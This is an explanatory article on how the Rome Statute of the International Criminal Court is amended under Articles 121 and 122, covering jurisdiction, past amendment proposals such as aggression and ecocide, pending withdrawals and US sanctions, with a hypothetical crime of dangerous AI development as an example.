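# Amending the Rome Statute to add new crimes: Article 121, the opt-in rule, and a possible crime of dangerous AI development

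## The International Criminal Court, its members and whom it can try

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court in The Hague that tries people for genocide, war crimes and a few other grave international crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, dates from 17 July 1998 and came into force on 1 July 2002. The states that have joined the treaty, called states parties or members, meet every year as the Assembly of States Parties (the Assembly), whose work includes debating and adopting amendments to the Statute.

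Article 121 sets out how amendments to the Rome Statute become binding. Most amendments bind every member once seven-eighths of the members have accepted them, but an amendment to Articles 5 to 8, which set out the crimes, binds only the members that accept it. Since 2010 the members have used the article to define the crime of aggression and to add several war crimes, most of them concerning weapons. They could also try to add an entirely new crime. One hypothetical example is building AI systems that an international rule prohibits as too dangerous. The Court's power to try people for that crime would depend on its ordinary jurisdiction rules, as modified by the amendment rules.

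The Court can try only human beings. Article 1 gives it power over "persons", and Article 25 limits this to natural persons, so neither a state nor a company can stand trial. If an army shells a hospital, the Prosecutor charges the commander who gave the order. If a company took part in a crime, the Prosecutor would have to charge a director or an employee.

### The four crimes

In the text of the Statute that the International Criminal Court publishes, Article 5 lists four crimes and the articles after it define them:

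- Genocide (Article 6): killing, or another of five listed acts, with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group in whole or in part.
- Crimes against humanity (Article 7): murder, enslavement, torture or another listed act, as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population and with knowledge of that attack.
- War crimes (Article 8): grave breaches of the 1949 Geneva Conventions and other serious violations of the law of armed conflict, from killing prisoners to using poisoned weapons.
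- Aggression (Article 8 bis): planning, preparing, starting or carrying out a use of armed force by one state against another that manifestly violates the UN Charter. Only someone able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it.

("Bis" is Latin for "twice" and marks an article that the members inserted later without renumbering the rest.)

The list of crimes is closed. Article 7 ends with a catch-all for "other inhumane acts of a similar character", but such an act must intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury and form part of an attack on civilians. Training a prohibited AI system in peacetime, with no attack on anyone under way, would fit none of the four definitions, however dangerous the system, so the court could not prosecute it without an amendment.

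### Territory, nationality and consent

Under Article 12(1), a state that joins the Statute accepts the Court's jurisdiction over the crimes in Article 5, so members do not accept the original crimes one by one. Article 12(2) also requires that the conduct took place on a member's territory or that the accused is a member's national. For a crime on board a ship or aircraft, the state of registration counts as the territorial state.

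Suppose that soldiers from country N, which has never joined the Court, are fighting in country M, which has. One of them shoots an enemy soldier who has laid down his arms and surrendered, a war crime under Article 8(2)(b)(vi). The Court can try the soldier from N because the shooting took place in M, which satisfies Article 12(2) regardless of his nationality. If he had taken the prisoner back across the border and shot him inside N, neither the place of the crime nor the nationality of the accused would give the Court jurisdiction, and it could act only with N's consent or on a decision of the UN Security Council. The victim's citizenship of M would make no difference, because jurisdiction under Article 12 does not depend on the victim's nationality.

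Cases of this sort are the main source of the Court's trouble with powerful non-members. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, describes American sanctions on a dozen of the Court's staff in retaliation for its investigations into US personnel in Afghanistan and its warrants for top Israeli officials over the war in Gaza. Neither the United States nor Israel is a member, but Afghanistan has been one since 2003, and the Court counts Palestine as one from April 2015. The territorial link can also be disputed, as when Canada told the United Nations in January 2015 that Palestine is not a state and so cannot join the treaty. The American objection is broader, and van den Berg (2026), in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, traces a further round of sanctions, due to take effect on 7 April 2027,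 to the dispute over whether the Court has any jurisdiction over non-members' nationals.

A non-member can also accept the Court's jurisdiction without joining, by lodging a declaration under Article 12(3) with the Registrar, the Court's chief administrator. The declaration accepts jurisdiction "with respect to the crime in question", and the state must then cooperate with the Court as a member would. Several states have done this, as Schabas (2020) notes in *Jurisdiction*, a chapter of a textbook on the Court. Ukraine is the best-known example. It joined only on 1 January 2025, but by then the Court had been seeking the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, for almost two years over alleged war crimes there. Ukraine's earlier declarations had given the Court jurisdiction over crimes committed on Ukrainian territory, even by nationals of a non-member such as Russia.

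Under Article 11, the Court can try only crimes committed after the Statute entered into force on 1 July 2002. For a state that joined later, jurisdiction starts when the Statute entered into force for that state, unless it has made an Article 12(3) declaration covering an earlier period.

### How a case starts

Even when a crime has a link to a member, the Court can act only through one of the three triggers in Article 13. Each concerns a "situation", such as a particular war, within which the Prosecutor later looks for individual suspects.

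Any member may refer a situation to the Prosecutor, even if the crimes did not affect that member. The Prosecutor may also open an investigation without a referral, based on information from governments, UN bodies, non-governmental organisations or other reliable sources. In that case, Article 15 requires a Pre-Trial Chamber, the judges who supervise the early stages of proceedings, to agree first that there is a reasonable basis to proceed.

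The remaining trigger is a referral by the UN Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. The links in Article 12(2) apply only to the other two triggers, so a Security Council referral can cover a crime by a non-member's national on a non-member's territory without the consent of the states concerned. Under Article 16, the Council may also suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months and may renew the suspension.

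Even then, the Court is a last resort. Under Article 17, a case is inadmissible if a state with jurisdiction over it, whether or not a member of the Court, is investigating or prosecuting, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. Proceedings meant to shield the suspect do not count, nor do proceedings delayed in a way that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. The same article excludes cases that are not grave enough. If the investigation began with a member's referral or on the Prosecutor's own initiative, Article 18 requires the Prosecutor to notify the states that would normally handle such crimes, and they have a month to reply that they are investigating. Country N could therefore prevent the Court from trying its soldier by genuinely investigating the shooting itself.

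These rules apply to genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Articles 15 bis and 15 ter set narrower rules for aggression. Unless the Security Council refers the situation, the Court cannot try anyone for aggression committed by a non-member's nationals or on its territory.

### Members and non-members

The Court has 125 members, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Rome Statute and other agreements*. Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) reports that seven of them have formally begun to leave.

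Leaving takes a year. The United Nations' *Burkina Faso* (2026), the official notice of that country's withdrawal, quotes the rule in Article 127(1): a withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notification, unless the state names a later date. An announcement alone does not start the clock. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger declared in 2025 that they were going, but they did not notify the Secretary-General until June 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database, in Verdragenbank's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, gives these exit dates for the first five:

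| State | Notification | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Mali | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Venezuela | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2027 |
| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 |

Nauru, now called Naoero, and Tajikistan followed in the autumn. If all seven states withdraw and no other state joins or leaves, membership will fall to 118 by the end of 2027. Each state remains a full member until its withdrawal takes effect, and is counted as one in determining whether seven-eighths of members have accepted an amendment. A state that leaves is still bound by the obligations it took on as a member.

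Some may still change their minds, as Hungary did. It gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, but its parliament voted in May 2026 to stay, by 133 to 37 according to Newsday. The United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) records that the government cancelled its notification on 29 May 2026, days before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Burundi did leave in 2017, as did the Philippines in 2019.

Members include France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa. The main non-members are the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel. The United States, Russia and Israel signed the Statute in 2000 but never ratified it, and signing alone does not make a state a member. China and India did not sign. The Coalition for the ICC's *ICC basics*, an introduction by a network of non-governmental organisations, also names Indonesia as a populous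 non-member and describes Asia, the Middle East and North Africa as particularly underrepresented.

### From an adopted text to a trial

Four things have to happen before anyone can stand trial for a new crime, and years can pass between them. News reports often say that states have "made" something an international crime when the Assembly has only voted for a text.

Adoption is the members' approval of the amendment's wording. It does not by itself bind any state, including those that voted in favour. Acceptance is a single state's formal consent to the adopted text. A state accepts by depositing an instrument of ratification or acceptance with the UN Secretary-General, often after parliamentary approval. Each state decides whether and when to do so.

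An amendment enters into force, meaning it becomes law for the states it binds, one year after the acceptances that Article 121 requires. The acceptances required and the states bound depend on whether the general seven-eighths rule or the special rule for crimes applies.

Jurisdiction is the Court's power to try a particular case. The Court can lack jurisdiction even when an amendment is in force, for instance because neither the accused nor the place has a link to a member, or because the conduct happened too early. The Court can also have jurisdiction without the consent of the accused's country, as when the soldier from country N faces trial for a war crime. Its jurisdiction is narrower for crimes added by amendment, because Article 121(5) also prevents it from trying a new crime committed by nationals, or on the territory, of members that have not accepted that crime.

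The aggression amendment shows how long the gaps between adoption, entry into force and jurisdiction can be. A conference of the members in Kampala, Uganda, adopted the definition in June 2010. States then began to accept it one by one, and it entered into force for the earliest of them years before the Court could use it, because Articles 15 bis and 15 ter set two extra conditions. Thirty members had to accept the amendment, and the Court could try only acts of aggression committed at least a year after the thirtieth acceptance. The members also had to decide, after 1 January 2017, to activate the jurisdiction. The International Criminal Court's *The crimes*, a summary of its jurisdiction, gives the starting date as 17 July 2018, just over eight years after the vote in Kampala.

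## How an amendment is proposed and adopted

Any single member can propose an amendment under Article 121(1) by sending the text to the UN Secretary-General, who must promptly circulate it to all the other members. The Statute allowed no proposals for its first seven years in force, so the earliest possible date was 1 July 2009. Non-members, the Court's judges and its Prosecutor cannot propose amendments to the crimes.

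### From a member's text to a vote

The Assembly decides whether to take up the proposal at its next meeting held at least three months after the Secretary-General notifies the members. Article 121(2) requires only a majority of the members present and voting for this decision. The Assembly can then deal with the proposal directly or convene a Review Conference, a special meeting of the members to consider amendments.

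Article 123 governs Review Conferences. It provided for the first to be held seven years after the Statute entered into force and named the list of crimes in Article 5 as a possible subject. That conference, held in Kampala in 2010, is the only one so far. Any member can ask for another, but a majority of all members, currently 63 votes, must approve. A Review Conference can give a proposal more time and attention than the Assembly can, but it needs the same majority to adopt an amendment.

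Under Article 121(3), members can adopt an amendment by consensus, which in diplomatic practice means that no state formally objects. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of all members must vote in favour. That is 84 of the current 125, and it will fall to 79 if all seven pending withdrawals take effect and no other state joins.

Because the threshold is a share of all members, being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Suppose 100 members attend a session, and 80 vote for a new crime, 5 vote against and 15 abstain. The amendment fails by four votes, though the same 80 votes would easily have been enough to take up the proposal.

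The three-month wait can delay a proposal by a year, since the Assembly's regular session usually falls in November or December. Members received Switzerland's proposal to make starvation a war crime in civil wars on 30 August 2019 and adopted it that December. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa submitted their proposal on ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, on 9 September 2024. Even if the Secretary-General had circulated it the same day, the three months would have ended on 9 December, two days after that year's session closed.

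### The Working Group and its preference for consensus

Most of the negotiation takes place before any of these votes, in the Working Group on Amendments. The Assembly created this group in 2009 to examine proposals and identify those the Assembly could adopt. An ambassador chairs it. At each meeting, sponsors may give an update on their texts and all delegations may comment. The group reports to the Assembly once a year and can recommend a text but cannot adopt one.

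The Assembly of States Parties' *Compilation informelle des propositions d'amendement au Statut de Rome* (2015) notes that a sponsor can bring a text to the group before formally submitting it to the United Nations. The sponsor can then find out who objects while the wording is still easy to change. Sierra Leone wants to add the slave trade to the crimes against humanity, and both slavery and the slave trade to the war crimes. It gave notice of its plan in May 2023, introduced the text in September 2024, and two months later invited other delegations to raise any concerns with it directly.

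The group has no deadline for finishing its work on a proposal. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) still lists proposals from 2009, and the group met only twice that year. Sponsors who see no prospect of success usually leave their proposals on the agenda and stop presenting them.

The members have adopted every amendment so far by consensus and have never used the two-thirds vote. Sponsors therefore have to work on removing objections, and a few determined opponents can hold up a text that would have the required 84 votes. Belgium, the most successful sponsor of new war crimes, postponed the part of its package on anti-personnel mines for this reason. It told the Working Group on Amendments that it had done so "in the spirit of compromise" and still favoured adoption by consensus, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the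 Working Group on Amendments* (2022). In talks on the crime of aggression in July 2025, several delegations called consensus the only acceptable basis for any new decision (Assembly of States Parties, 2025), and the special session that followed adopted no amendment.

This caution is practical, because an adopted amendment still needs acceptances, and a government that lost the vote in the Assembly is unlikely to ask its parliament to approve acceptance. Under Article 121, a sponsor with 84 firm supporters could still force a vote and get its amendment adopted, but it would then depend on the same supporters for the acceptances.

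### The proposals of 2009

Several members submitted amendments as soon as the seven years were over. In November 2009 the Assembly sent the definition of aggression, a short Belgian text on weapons and the possible deletion of Article 124 to the Kampala conference. Article 124 lets a new member keep war crimes by its nationals or on its territory outside the Court's jurisdiction for seven years. The Assembly referred other proposals to the new Working Group, including three on nuclear weapons, drug trafficking and terrorism. None of these three has become part of the Statute.

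Mexico's proposal, which the Secretary-General circulated on 29 October 2009, would add the use of nuclear weapons to the list of war crimes in international armed conflicts. Mexico argued that nuclear weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and that it made no sense for the Statute to list poison, gas and expanding bullets but omit a far more destructive weapon. To reassure the nuclear powers, Mexico said the amendment would not cover possession, would apply only to members that accepted it, and would leave the Statute's rules on self-defence available to an accused. The members did not reach a consensus. France and the United Kingdom are both members with nuclear weapons, and either could block consensus by objecting. Mexico said in 2022 that it was keeping the proposal on the agenda, and briefly presented it again in 2024.

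Trinidad and Tobago, joined by Belize, proposed adding international drug trafficking to Article 5 as a fifth crime. Trinidad and Tobago's 1989 request for a court to try drug traffickers had revived United Nations work on an international criminal court. The proposed amendment covered organising, financing or carrying on large-scale cross-border trafficking, and related murders, kidnappings and attacks on buildings, provided that the acts threatened the peace, order and security of a state or region. The sponsors argued that some countries lack the means to prosecute drug lords themselves. They have never withdrawn the proposal, but Trinidad and Tobago gave the Working Group no update in 2022 and chose not to present it in 2024.

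The Netherlands proposed adding terrorism to the Statute. States have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism, so the proposal would have listed the crime in Article 5 and left the definition for later, as the 1998 treaty had done with aggression. The Netherlands withdrew the proposal at a meeting of the Working Group on 5 June 2013.

### The ecocide proposal

The proposal to add ecocide is the most developed attempt since then to add a crime to Article 5. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Rome Statute of the International Crime Court* traces the idea at the international level to the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, who raised it at a UN conference in 1972. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, first called for it in the Assembly in December 2019. In 2020 a campaign group, the Stop Ecocide Foundation, set up a panel of lawyers to write a definition, which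 they finished in June 2021. *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly* (Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) reports that Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa used that definition in the amendment they submitted in 2024.

The amendment would add a paragraph on environmental destruction to the preamble, list ecocide as item (e) in Article 5 and define it in a new Article 8 ter ("ter" is Latin for "three times"). The definition covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows that they are substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that is also either widespread or long-term. Its main terms have definitions of their own:

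- Severe damage involves very serious harm to any element of the environment, including grave effects on human life or on natural, cultural or economic resources.
- Widespread damage extends beyond a limited area, crosses a border, or affects a whole ecosystem, a whole species or a large number of people.
- Long-term damage is irreversible, or nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time.
- A wanton act shows reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

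Suppose the director of a mining company orders staff to dump toxic waste into a river that flows into a neighbouring country, knowing that this will probably poison the river for decades. If the dumping breaks national or international law, it meets the definition because it is unlawful. If it is legal where it happens, the Prosecutor has to show that it was wanton by comparing the likely damage with the benefits of the mine.

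Under the panel's draft, the director would only have to know that damage was substantially likely, a standard close to recklessness. Article 30, the Statute's default rule on intent and knowledge, normally requires a person to be aware that a consequence is almost sure to follow. The panel thought this too strict for environmental harm, which is often hard to predict. The draft Elements of the crime, a more detailed list of what the Prosecutor must prove, also do not require that the damage actually occur, only that the act was substantially likely to cause it.

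In their commentary, the sponsors try to calm fears that ordinary industry would become criminal. They name housing, transport, energy and food production as activities that can do serious harm while meeting essential needs. The definition excludes these activities if they are legal, socially beneficial, run to minimise the damage, and less harmful than the available alternatives.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo became the first African state to back an international crime of ecocide, in October 2024. The ICC Bar Association also lists Nigeria, the Republic of Congo and Burundi as backing it in 2025. Some of this support counts for less in the Assembly than it seems to, because Burundi is no longer a member and has no vote, and the Congolese environment minister spoke of a crime under Article 7, which would make ecocide a crime against humanity instead of a separate crime. Stop Ecocide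 International's campaign page *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening* also reports that a commission of 17 states in the Congo Basin has called for an international crime, as did Iran, which is not a member either, in October 2026.

In October 2025, a vote at the World Conservation Congress, a meeting of governments and environmental groups, gave a rough test of opinion on a resolution endorsing the crime of ecocide. The head of Stop Ecocide International told The Brussels Times (*Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*) that 46 states voted, with more in favour than abstaining and only a handful against. The opponents included Norway, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, of which only Norway is a member of the Court. Even if all 46 states had been members and had voted yes, they would have been 38 votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to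 adopt an amendment.

Vanuatu presented the amendment in September and the draft Elements in November, but the Working Group's 2024 report does not record any objections or other responses from delegations. The published criticism comes mainly from lawyers. Killean, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *Ecocide Question*, debate whether the definition is too broad, too vague or incomplete, and whether it suits a court whose crimes have centred on harm to people. Because a breach of national law is enough to make an act "unlawful" under the definition, the same discharge of waste could be unlawful in one country and not in another. The panel included national law because international law contains few absolute bans on polluting, and it relied on the "wanton" test for countries whose own laws are too weak. That test, however, would require judges to weigh damage to a forest or a fishery against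 jobs and tax revenue.

There are now alternatives to the amendment. In late 2025, the Court's Prosecutor issued a policy on charging environmental damage under the four existing crimes, but it cannot reach reckless peacetime harm that fits none of them. *Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) examines a proposal to add environmental destruction to a planned UN treaty on crimes against humanity, which would oblige states to prosecute such crimes in their own courts. This would not require a vote in the Assembly, but the destruction would still have to be part of an attack on a civilian population.

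The Assembly has not adopted the ecocide amendment. The Working Group focused mainly on aggression in 2025, and The Brussels Times wrote that it was too soon to expect the necessary majority. The Assembly's 2026 session, which runs from 30 November to 7 December, is also shorter than usual. The Assembly's governing Bureau moved it from New York to The Hague because of American sanctions and visa restrictions, and *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) notes that the session was cut from eleven days to eight.

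### Why the war-crimes amendments passed

No amendment has yet added a crime to the list in Article 5. The amendment on aggression defined a crime that had been on the list since 1998. The other adopted amendments on crimes all extended the list of war crimes in Article 8.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Circulated or introduced | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison, gas and expanding bullets in civil wars | Belgium | 2009 | 8 | Adopted 2010 |
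| Biological weapons, undetectable fragments, blinding lasers | Belgium | 2009, again in 2017 | 8 | Adopted 2017 |
| Starvation of civilians in civil wars | Switzerland | 2019 | 8 | Adopted 2019 |
| Anti-personnel mines | Belgium | 2009 | 8 | Postponed |
| Nuclear weapons | Mexico | 2009 | 8 | Not adopted |
| Drug trafficking | Trinidad and Tobago, Belize | 2009 | 5 | Not adopted |
| Terrorism | Netherlands | 2009 | 5 | Withdrawn 2013 |
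| Slavery and the slave trade | Sierra Leone | 2024 | 7 and 8 | Not adopted |
| Ecocide | Vanuatu, Fiji, Samoa | 2024 | 5 and new 8 ter | Not adopted |

The 2010 and 2019 amendments required very little of governments. Using poison or starving civilians was already a war crime in a conflict between states, and the members only extended the same prohibition to civil wars. The weapons in the 2017 amendment were new to the Statute, but Belgium could cite treaties against them. By November 2014 the convention on biological weapons had 170 parties, the protocol on undetectable fragments had 113 and the one on blinding lasers had 103.

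Belgium also cut its text whenever other members objected. An early version would have punished military preparations for using chemical weapons, but Belgium deleted this because the Statute's other weapons crimes cover only use. It also removed the words "in violation of" before the names of the treaties. With those words, the new crime might not have applied to nationals of a state that had accepted the amendment but not joined the relevant treaty.

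However, an amendment can fail even when it is based on a widely supported treaty. The ban on anti-personnel mines had 162 parties, far more than the protocol on blinding lasers, but Belgium still had to set aside its proposal on mines. Mexico's amendment was only a few words long and belonged in Article 8, but it concerned weapons on which some members base their defence. The amendments that passed were narrow, and no member cared enough about keeping the conduct legal to block them.

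A crime of dangerous AI development would be closer to ecocide than to any of these. It would cover peacetime conduct by companies as well as governments, and would probably be defined more by the risk of harm than by harm already done. Its sponsors would have a better argument if most members had already joined a treaty prohibiting the AI systems concerned, because they could then present the amendment, as Belgium did, as a penalty for something already forbidden.

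### Changes that need no acceptance by each state

Under Article 122, changes to purely institutional provisions avoid the long wait for individual states to accept them. These provisions cover matters such as how the judges divide into chambers, how long they serve and how the Court removes an official for misconduct. Any member can propose such a change at any time. The Assembly or a Review Conference adopts it by consensus or by two-thirds of all members, and six months later it binds every member, including those that voted against it.

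Article 122 covers only the provisions it lists, and the list leaves out some matters that look just as administrative. It includes the judges' terms of office but not the Registrar's. In 2020 a group of independent experts recommended that the Registrar serve a single term of seven to nine years instead of five years with one possible re-election. That change would have needed an ordinary amendment with acceptances by seven-eighths of the members. The Working Group rejected the idea in November 2024. The list does not include the crimes, so no one can use Article 122 to add one.

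Article 9 covers the Elements of Crimes, the separate document to which the draft Elements of ecocide would be added. Any member state, the Prosecutor, or an absolute majority of the judges can propose a change to it. Two-thirds of the Assembly's members must adopt the change, and no state has to ratify it. The Elements help the judges interpret the Statute but must be consistent with it, so the Assembly cannot create a new crime by amending them.

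The Elements can still affect who is convicted. The ecocide sponsors suggest adding a footnote to clarify that a defence of mistake of law may be available. This defence could protect a company official who relied in good faith on an environmental regulator's permit, if a court later decided that the regulator had no power to issue it. The Assembly could add or change the footnote with 84 votes, but the footnote would have no effect until Article 8 ter became part of the Statute.

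## The general rule: seven-eighths accept, then all are bound

Article 121(4) governs when an adopted amendment becomes law, unless the amendment changes the institutional provisions listed in Article 122 or the crimes themselves. Under the treaty text reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *Final Clauses*, an amendment enters into force "for all States Parties" one year after seven-eighths of them have deposited their instruments of ratification or acceptance.

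The amendment binds no member, not even those that have accepted it, until a year after seven-eighths of the members have accepted. It then binds every member, including those that refused.

### 110 acceptances, or 16 members that do nothing

Seven-eighths of the 125 members is 109.375, so 110 must accept. Once the amendment takes effect, it binds every member, including the 15 or fewer that held out. If 16 or more hold out, it does not take effect for anyone.

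Those 16 members do not have to object or act together. A government that supports the amendment but never puts it before parliament has the same effect as one that opposes it. The threshold is also much higher than the one for adoption. An amendment adopted in the Assembly with exactly 84 votes would need all 84 of those members, and 26 more, to accept it.

Article 121 sets no deadline, so acceptances can accumulate for decades. It also sets no date for counting the members. The natural reading is that the seven-eighths applies to the current membership, in which case the number of acceptances required changes as states join and leave. If all seven pending withdrawals take effect and no other state joins, 104 of the remaining 118 members would have to accept, and 15 could block. An amendment therefore becomes slightly easier to bring into force when a state that has not accepted it withdraws.

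### Leaving at once

Article 121(6) lets a member that has not accepted the amendment leave the Court immediately, instead of after the usual year. The member must give notice no later than one year after the amendment enters into force.

Suppose the 110th acceptance arrives on 1 March 2030. The amendment enters into force on 1 March 2031, and a member that has not accepted it has until 1 March 2032 to use the special exit. The right to leave this way appears to begin with the 110th acceptance, because the only condition is that seven-eighths have accepted. A member that opposes the amendment could therefore leave before 1 March 2031 and never be bound by it. Even a member that voted for the amendment in the Assembly can use the special exit, as long as it has not deposited an acceptance.

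A state that opposed the amendment and decided early to leave could get much the same result through ordinary withdrawal. If it gave notice a week after the 110th acceptance, the amendment would bind it for only a week. The special exit is more useful to a government that hesitates, because it can remain bound by the amendment for up to a year and still leave on the day it chooses.

Under Article 127(2), a state that leaves must still pay any contributions that fell due while it was a member. It must also keep cooperating with investigations and trials that began before it left, and the Court can continue with any matter already before it. If the judges issued an arrest warrant in January for a man living in a country that left in February, its police would still have to arrest him. But an immediate exit deprives the Prosecutor of the year in which to open new investigations while the state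 still has a full duty to cooperate.

### Consent given in advance

Under international law, a treaty normally binds only the states that consent to it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work, an amendment likewise does not bind an existing party that has not agreed to it. But the Convention lets the parties to a treaty choose a different rule, and the states that negotiated the Rome Statute did so in Article 121(4).

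A state that joins the Statute accepts that rule along with the rest of the treaty. Article 120 forbids reservations, which are statements by which a joining state excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself. So no member could have joined on condition that every future amendment needed its approval. When an amendment later binds a member against its will, the legal basis is the consent the member gave on joining.

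This is a weak kind of consent, because a government that joined in 2002 agreed to a procedure without knowing how 110 other governments might use it thirty years later. The high threshold and the special right to withdraw limit the risk.

The rule is also practical, because many parts of the Statute have to be the same for every member. The Registrar's term, for example, cannot be five years for Kenya and eight for Peru. It is easier to apply a new crime to only some members, because the judges can check in each case where the conduct took place and the accused's nationality. The Statute has a separate rule for amendments to the crimes, but lawyers disagree about whether a wholly new crime, such as dangerous AI development, could instead come under the general rule and bind every member.

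### The test case: deleting Article 124

Only one adopted amendment has clearly depended on the general rule. The Assembly adopted it on 26 November 2015. The United Nations' official notice to governments, *Amendment to article 124 of the Rome Statute* (2016), gives its full text: "Article 124 of the Rome Statute is deleted."

It is hard to think of an amendment that would be easier for governments to accept than deleting this article. A state can claim the article's seven-year exemption for war crimes only "on becoming a party", so existing members had nothing to lose. The change would affect only states that joined later, which had no vote on it.

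Even so, they have been slow. The dates in the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendment to article 124 of the Rome Statute*, the official list of acceptances, give these totals up to November 2025:

| Year | Acceptances | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 3 |
| 2017 | 3 | 6 |
| 2018 | 5 | 11 |
| 2019 | 2 | 13 |
| 2020 | 2 | 15 |
| 2021 | 0 | 15 |
| 2022 | 3 | 18 |
| 2023 | 2 | 20 |
| 2024 | 3 | 23 |
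| 2025 | 4 | 27 |

The Assembly of States Parties counted 28 acceptances in July 2026, 82 short of the 110 needed. At the average rate of 2.7 a year, the 110th would arrive in about 2057, and Article 124 would be deleted a year later. If membership falls to 118, it would take about two years less.

Even this estimate may be optimistic. The first 27 states to accept are all European except Uruguay, Seychelles and Timor-Leste, and Europe does not have enough ICC members to supply the other 82 acceptances. Canada, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom were not on the list of accepting states in November 2025.

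Because of this delay, Article 124 was still in force when Ukraine ratified the Statute in 2024, nine years after the Assembly had voted to delete the article. Ukraine used it to exclude war crimes by its own nationals from the Court's jurisdiction for seven years.

One minor amendment is limited evidence of how long amendments take under the general rule. Governments may have been slow to accept it because it matters so little, and they might move faster on something they cared about. But the Rome Statute, with a worldwide campaign behind it, took eleven years to gather 110 ratifications, from July 1998 to July 2009. Any amendment under the general rule would probably take at least that long to take effect.

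### What the United States wants

The general rule became important in 2026 because the United States is asking members to amend the Statute so that the Court has no jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states, even when they commit crimes on a member's territory.

American officials had already pressed for such an amendment before the Assembly's session in December 2025, but the members declined, Asem reports in *ICC shuns US demands to drop Israel war crimes probe*. The officials also wanted the Court to drop its investigations in Palestine and Afghanistan. That same month, the US government was seeking a guarantee that the Court would not prosecute President Trump, according to L'Orient Today's *US threatens new ICC sanctions unless court pledges not to prosecute Trump*.

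On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury placed the whole Court on its sanctions list. It had previously listed only individuals, such as the Court's president, Tomoko Akane. The listing blocks the Court's assets under American control and restricts its dealings with Americans. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the Treasury also issued four licences for certain dealings with the Court, one of which allows it to keep operating for 180 days. The State Department said this would give members time to show "meaningful progress" towards meeting American concerns. *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) notes that the licence expires on 7 April 2027. After that date, a bank or supplier that serves the Court would risk American penalties.

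The United States also wants immunity for heads of state and an end to the Palestine investigation, according to Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, whom the legal scholar Mark Kersten cites in *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (Justice in Conflict, 2026). Immunity would require amending Article 27, under which holding high office does not protect anyone from prosecution. The members cannot end an investigation by amending the Statute's general rules unless they remove the jurisdiction on which it depends. Otherwise, closing a case is up to the Prosecutor and the judges.

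### Which amendment rule would apply

To meet the main demand, the members would have to add an exception to Article 12(2), so that a crime on a member's territory no longer gave the Court jurisdiction if the accused was a national of a non-member state. The Statute already contains a similar exception for aggression. The American proposal would extend it to genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

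In the current text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, the special rule for crimes covers amendments to "articles 5, 6, 7 and 8". Articles 12 and 27 are not among them, nor are they in Article 122's list of institutional provisions, so the general rule applies and 110 members would have to accept the change. This conclusion could depend on the drafting, since a sponsor might try to write the exception into the definition of war crimes in Article 8. Three diplomats told Reuters just before the Assembly's 2026 session that nobody had made a concrete proposal to amend the Statute, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ICC discusses planned US sanctions*.

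An amendment could not take effect before the sanctions do. If a member had submitted a text as soon as the session closed, and the Secretary-General had circulated it on 8 December 2026, a special session could have adopted it on 8 March 2027 at the earliest, a month before the deadline. Even if 110 governments had accepted it that day, it would not have entered into force until 8 March 2028. The US government might treat an adopted text as enough progress to postpone the sanctions, but adoption alone would not change the Court's powers.

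Finding 16 members to block the amendment would not be difficult. Ukraine, Palestine and Bangladesh have a direct interest in refusing, because the Court's cases against Russian, Israeli and Myanmar suspects depend on crimes committed at least partly on their territory. The European Union's 27 countries are all members of the Court and could block the amendment on their own. They could do this by not ratifying, without openly defying the United States.

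If 110 members did accept, the amendment would bind Ukraine as well. The Court could no longer try a Russian soldier for a new war crime committed in Ukraine unless Russia consented or the Security Council referred the situation. Ukraine could leave under Article 121(6), but the Court would then lose its ordinary jurisdiction over Ukrainian territory altogether. This special right to leave helps only states that think an amendment gives the Court too much power.

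### The argument over consent

The United States bases its case on consent. In August 2026, the State Department's *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* announced sanctions on Akane and a senior trial lawyer, accusing them of pursuing officials "whose government has not consented to ICC jurisdiction". International lawyer Marc Weller's analysis for EJIL: Talk!, *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), connects this objection to an old principle that no international body can judge a state's conduct without that state's agreement. The United States, Israel, Russia and Myanmar extend the principle to their nationals.

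The US government adds that its forces are unusually exposed because it sends them around the world. DW reports that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sees a danger to Americans who carry out the president's immigration policies or attack suspected drug boats in international waters. The boat example is legally plausible. The high seas belong to no state, but a boat's state of registration counts as the territorial state, so the Court could have jurisdiction over a foreign crew's attack on a boat registered in a member state.

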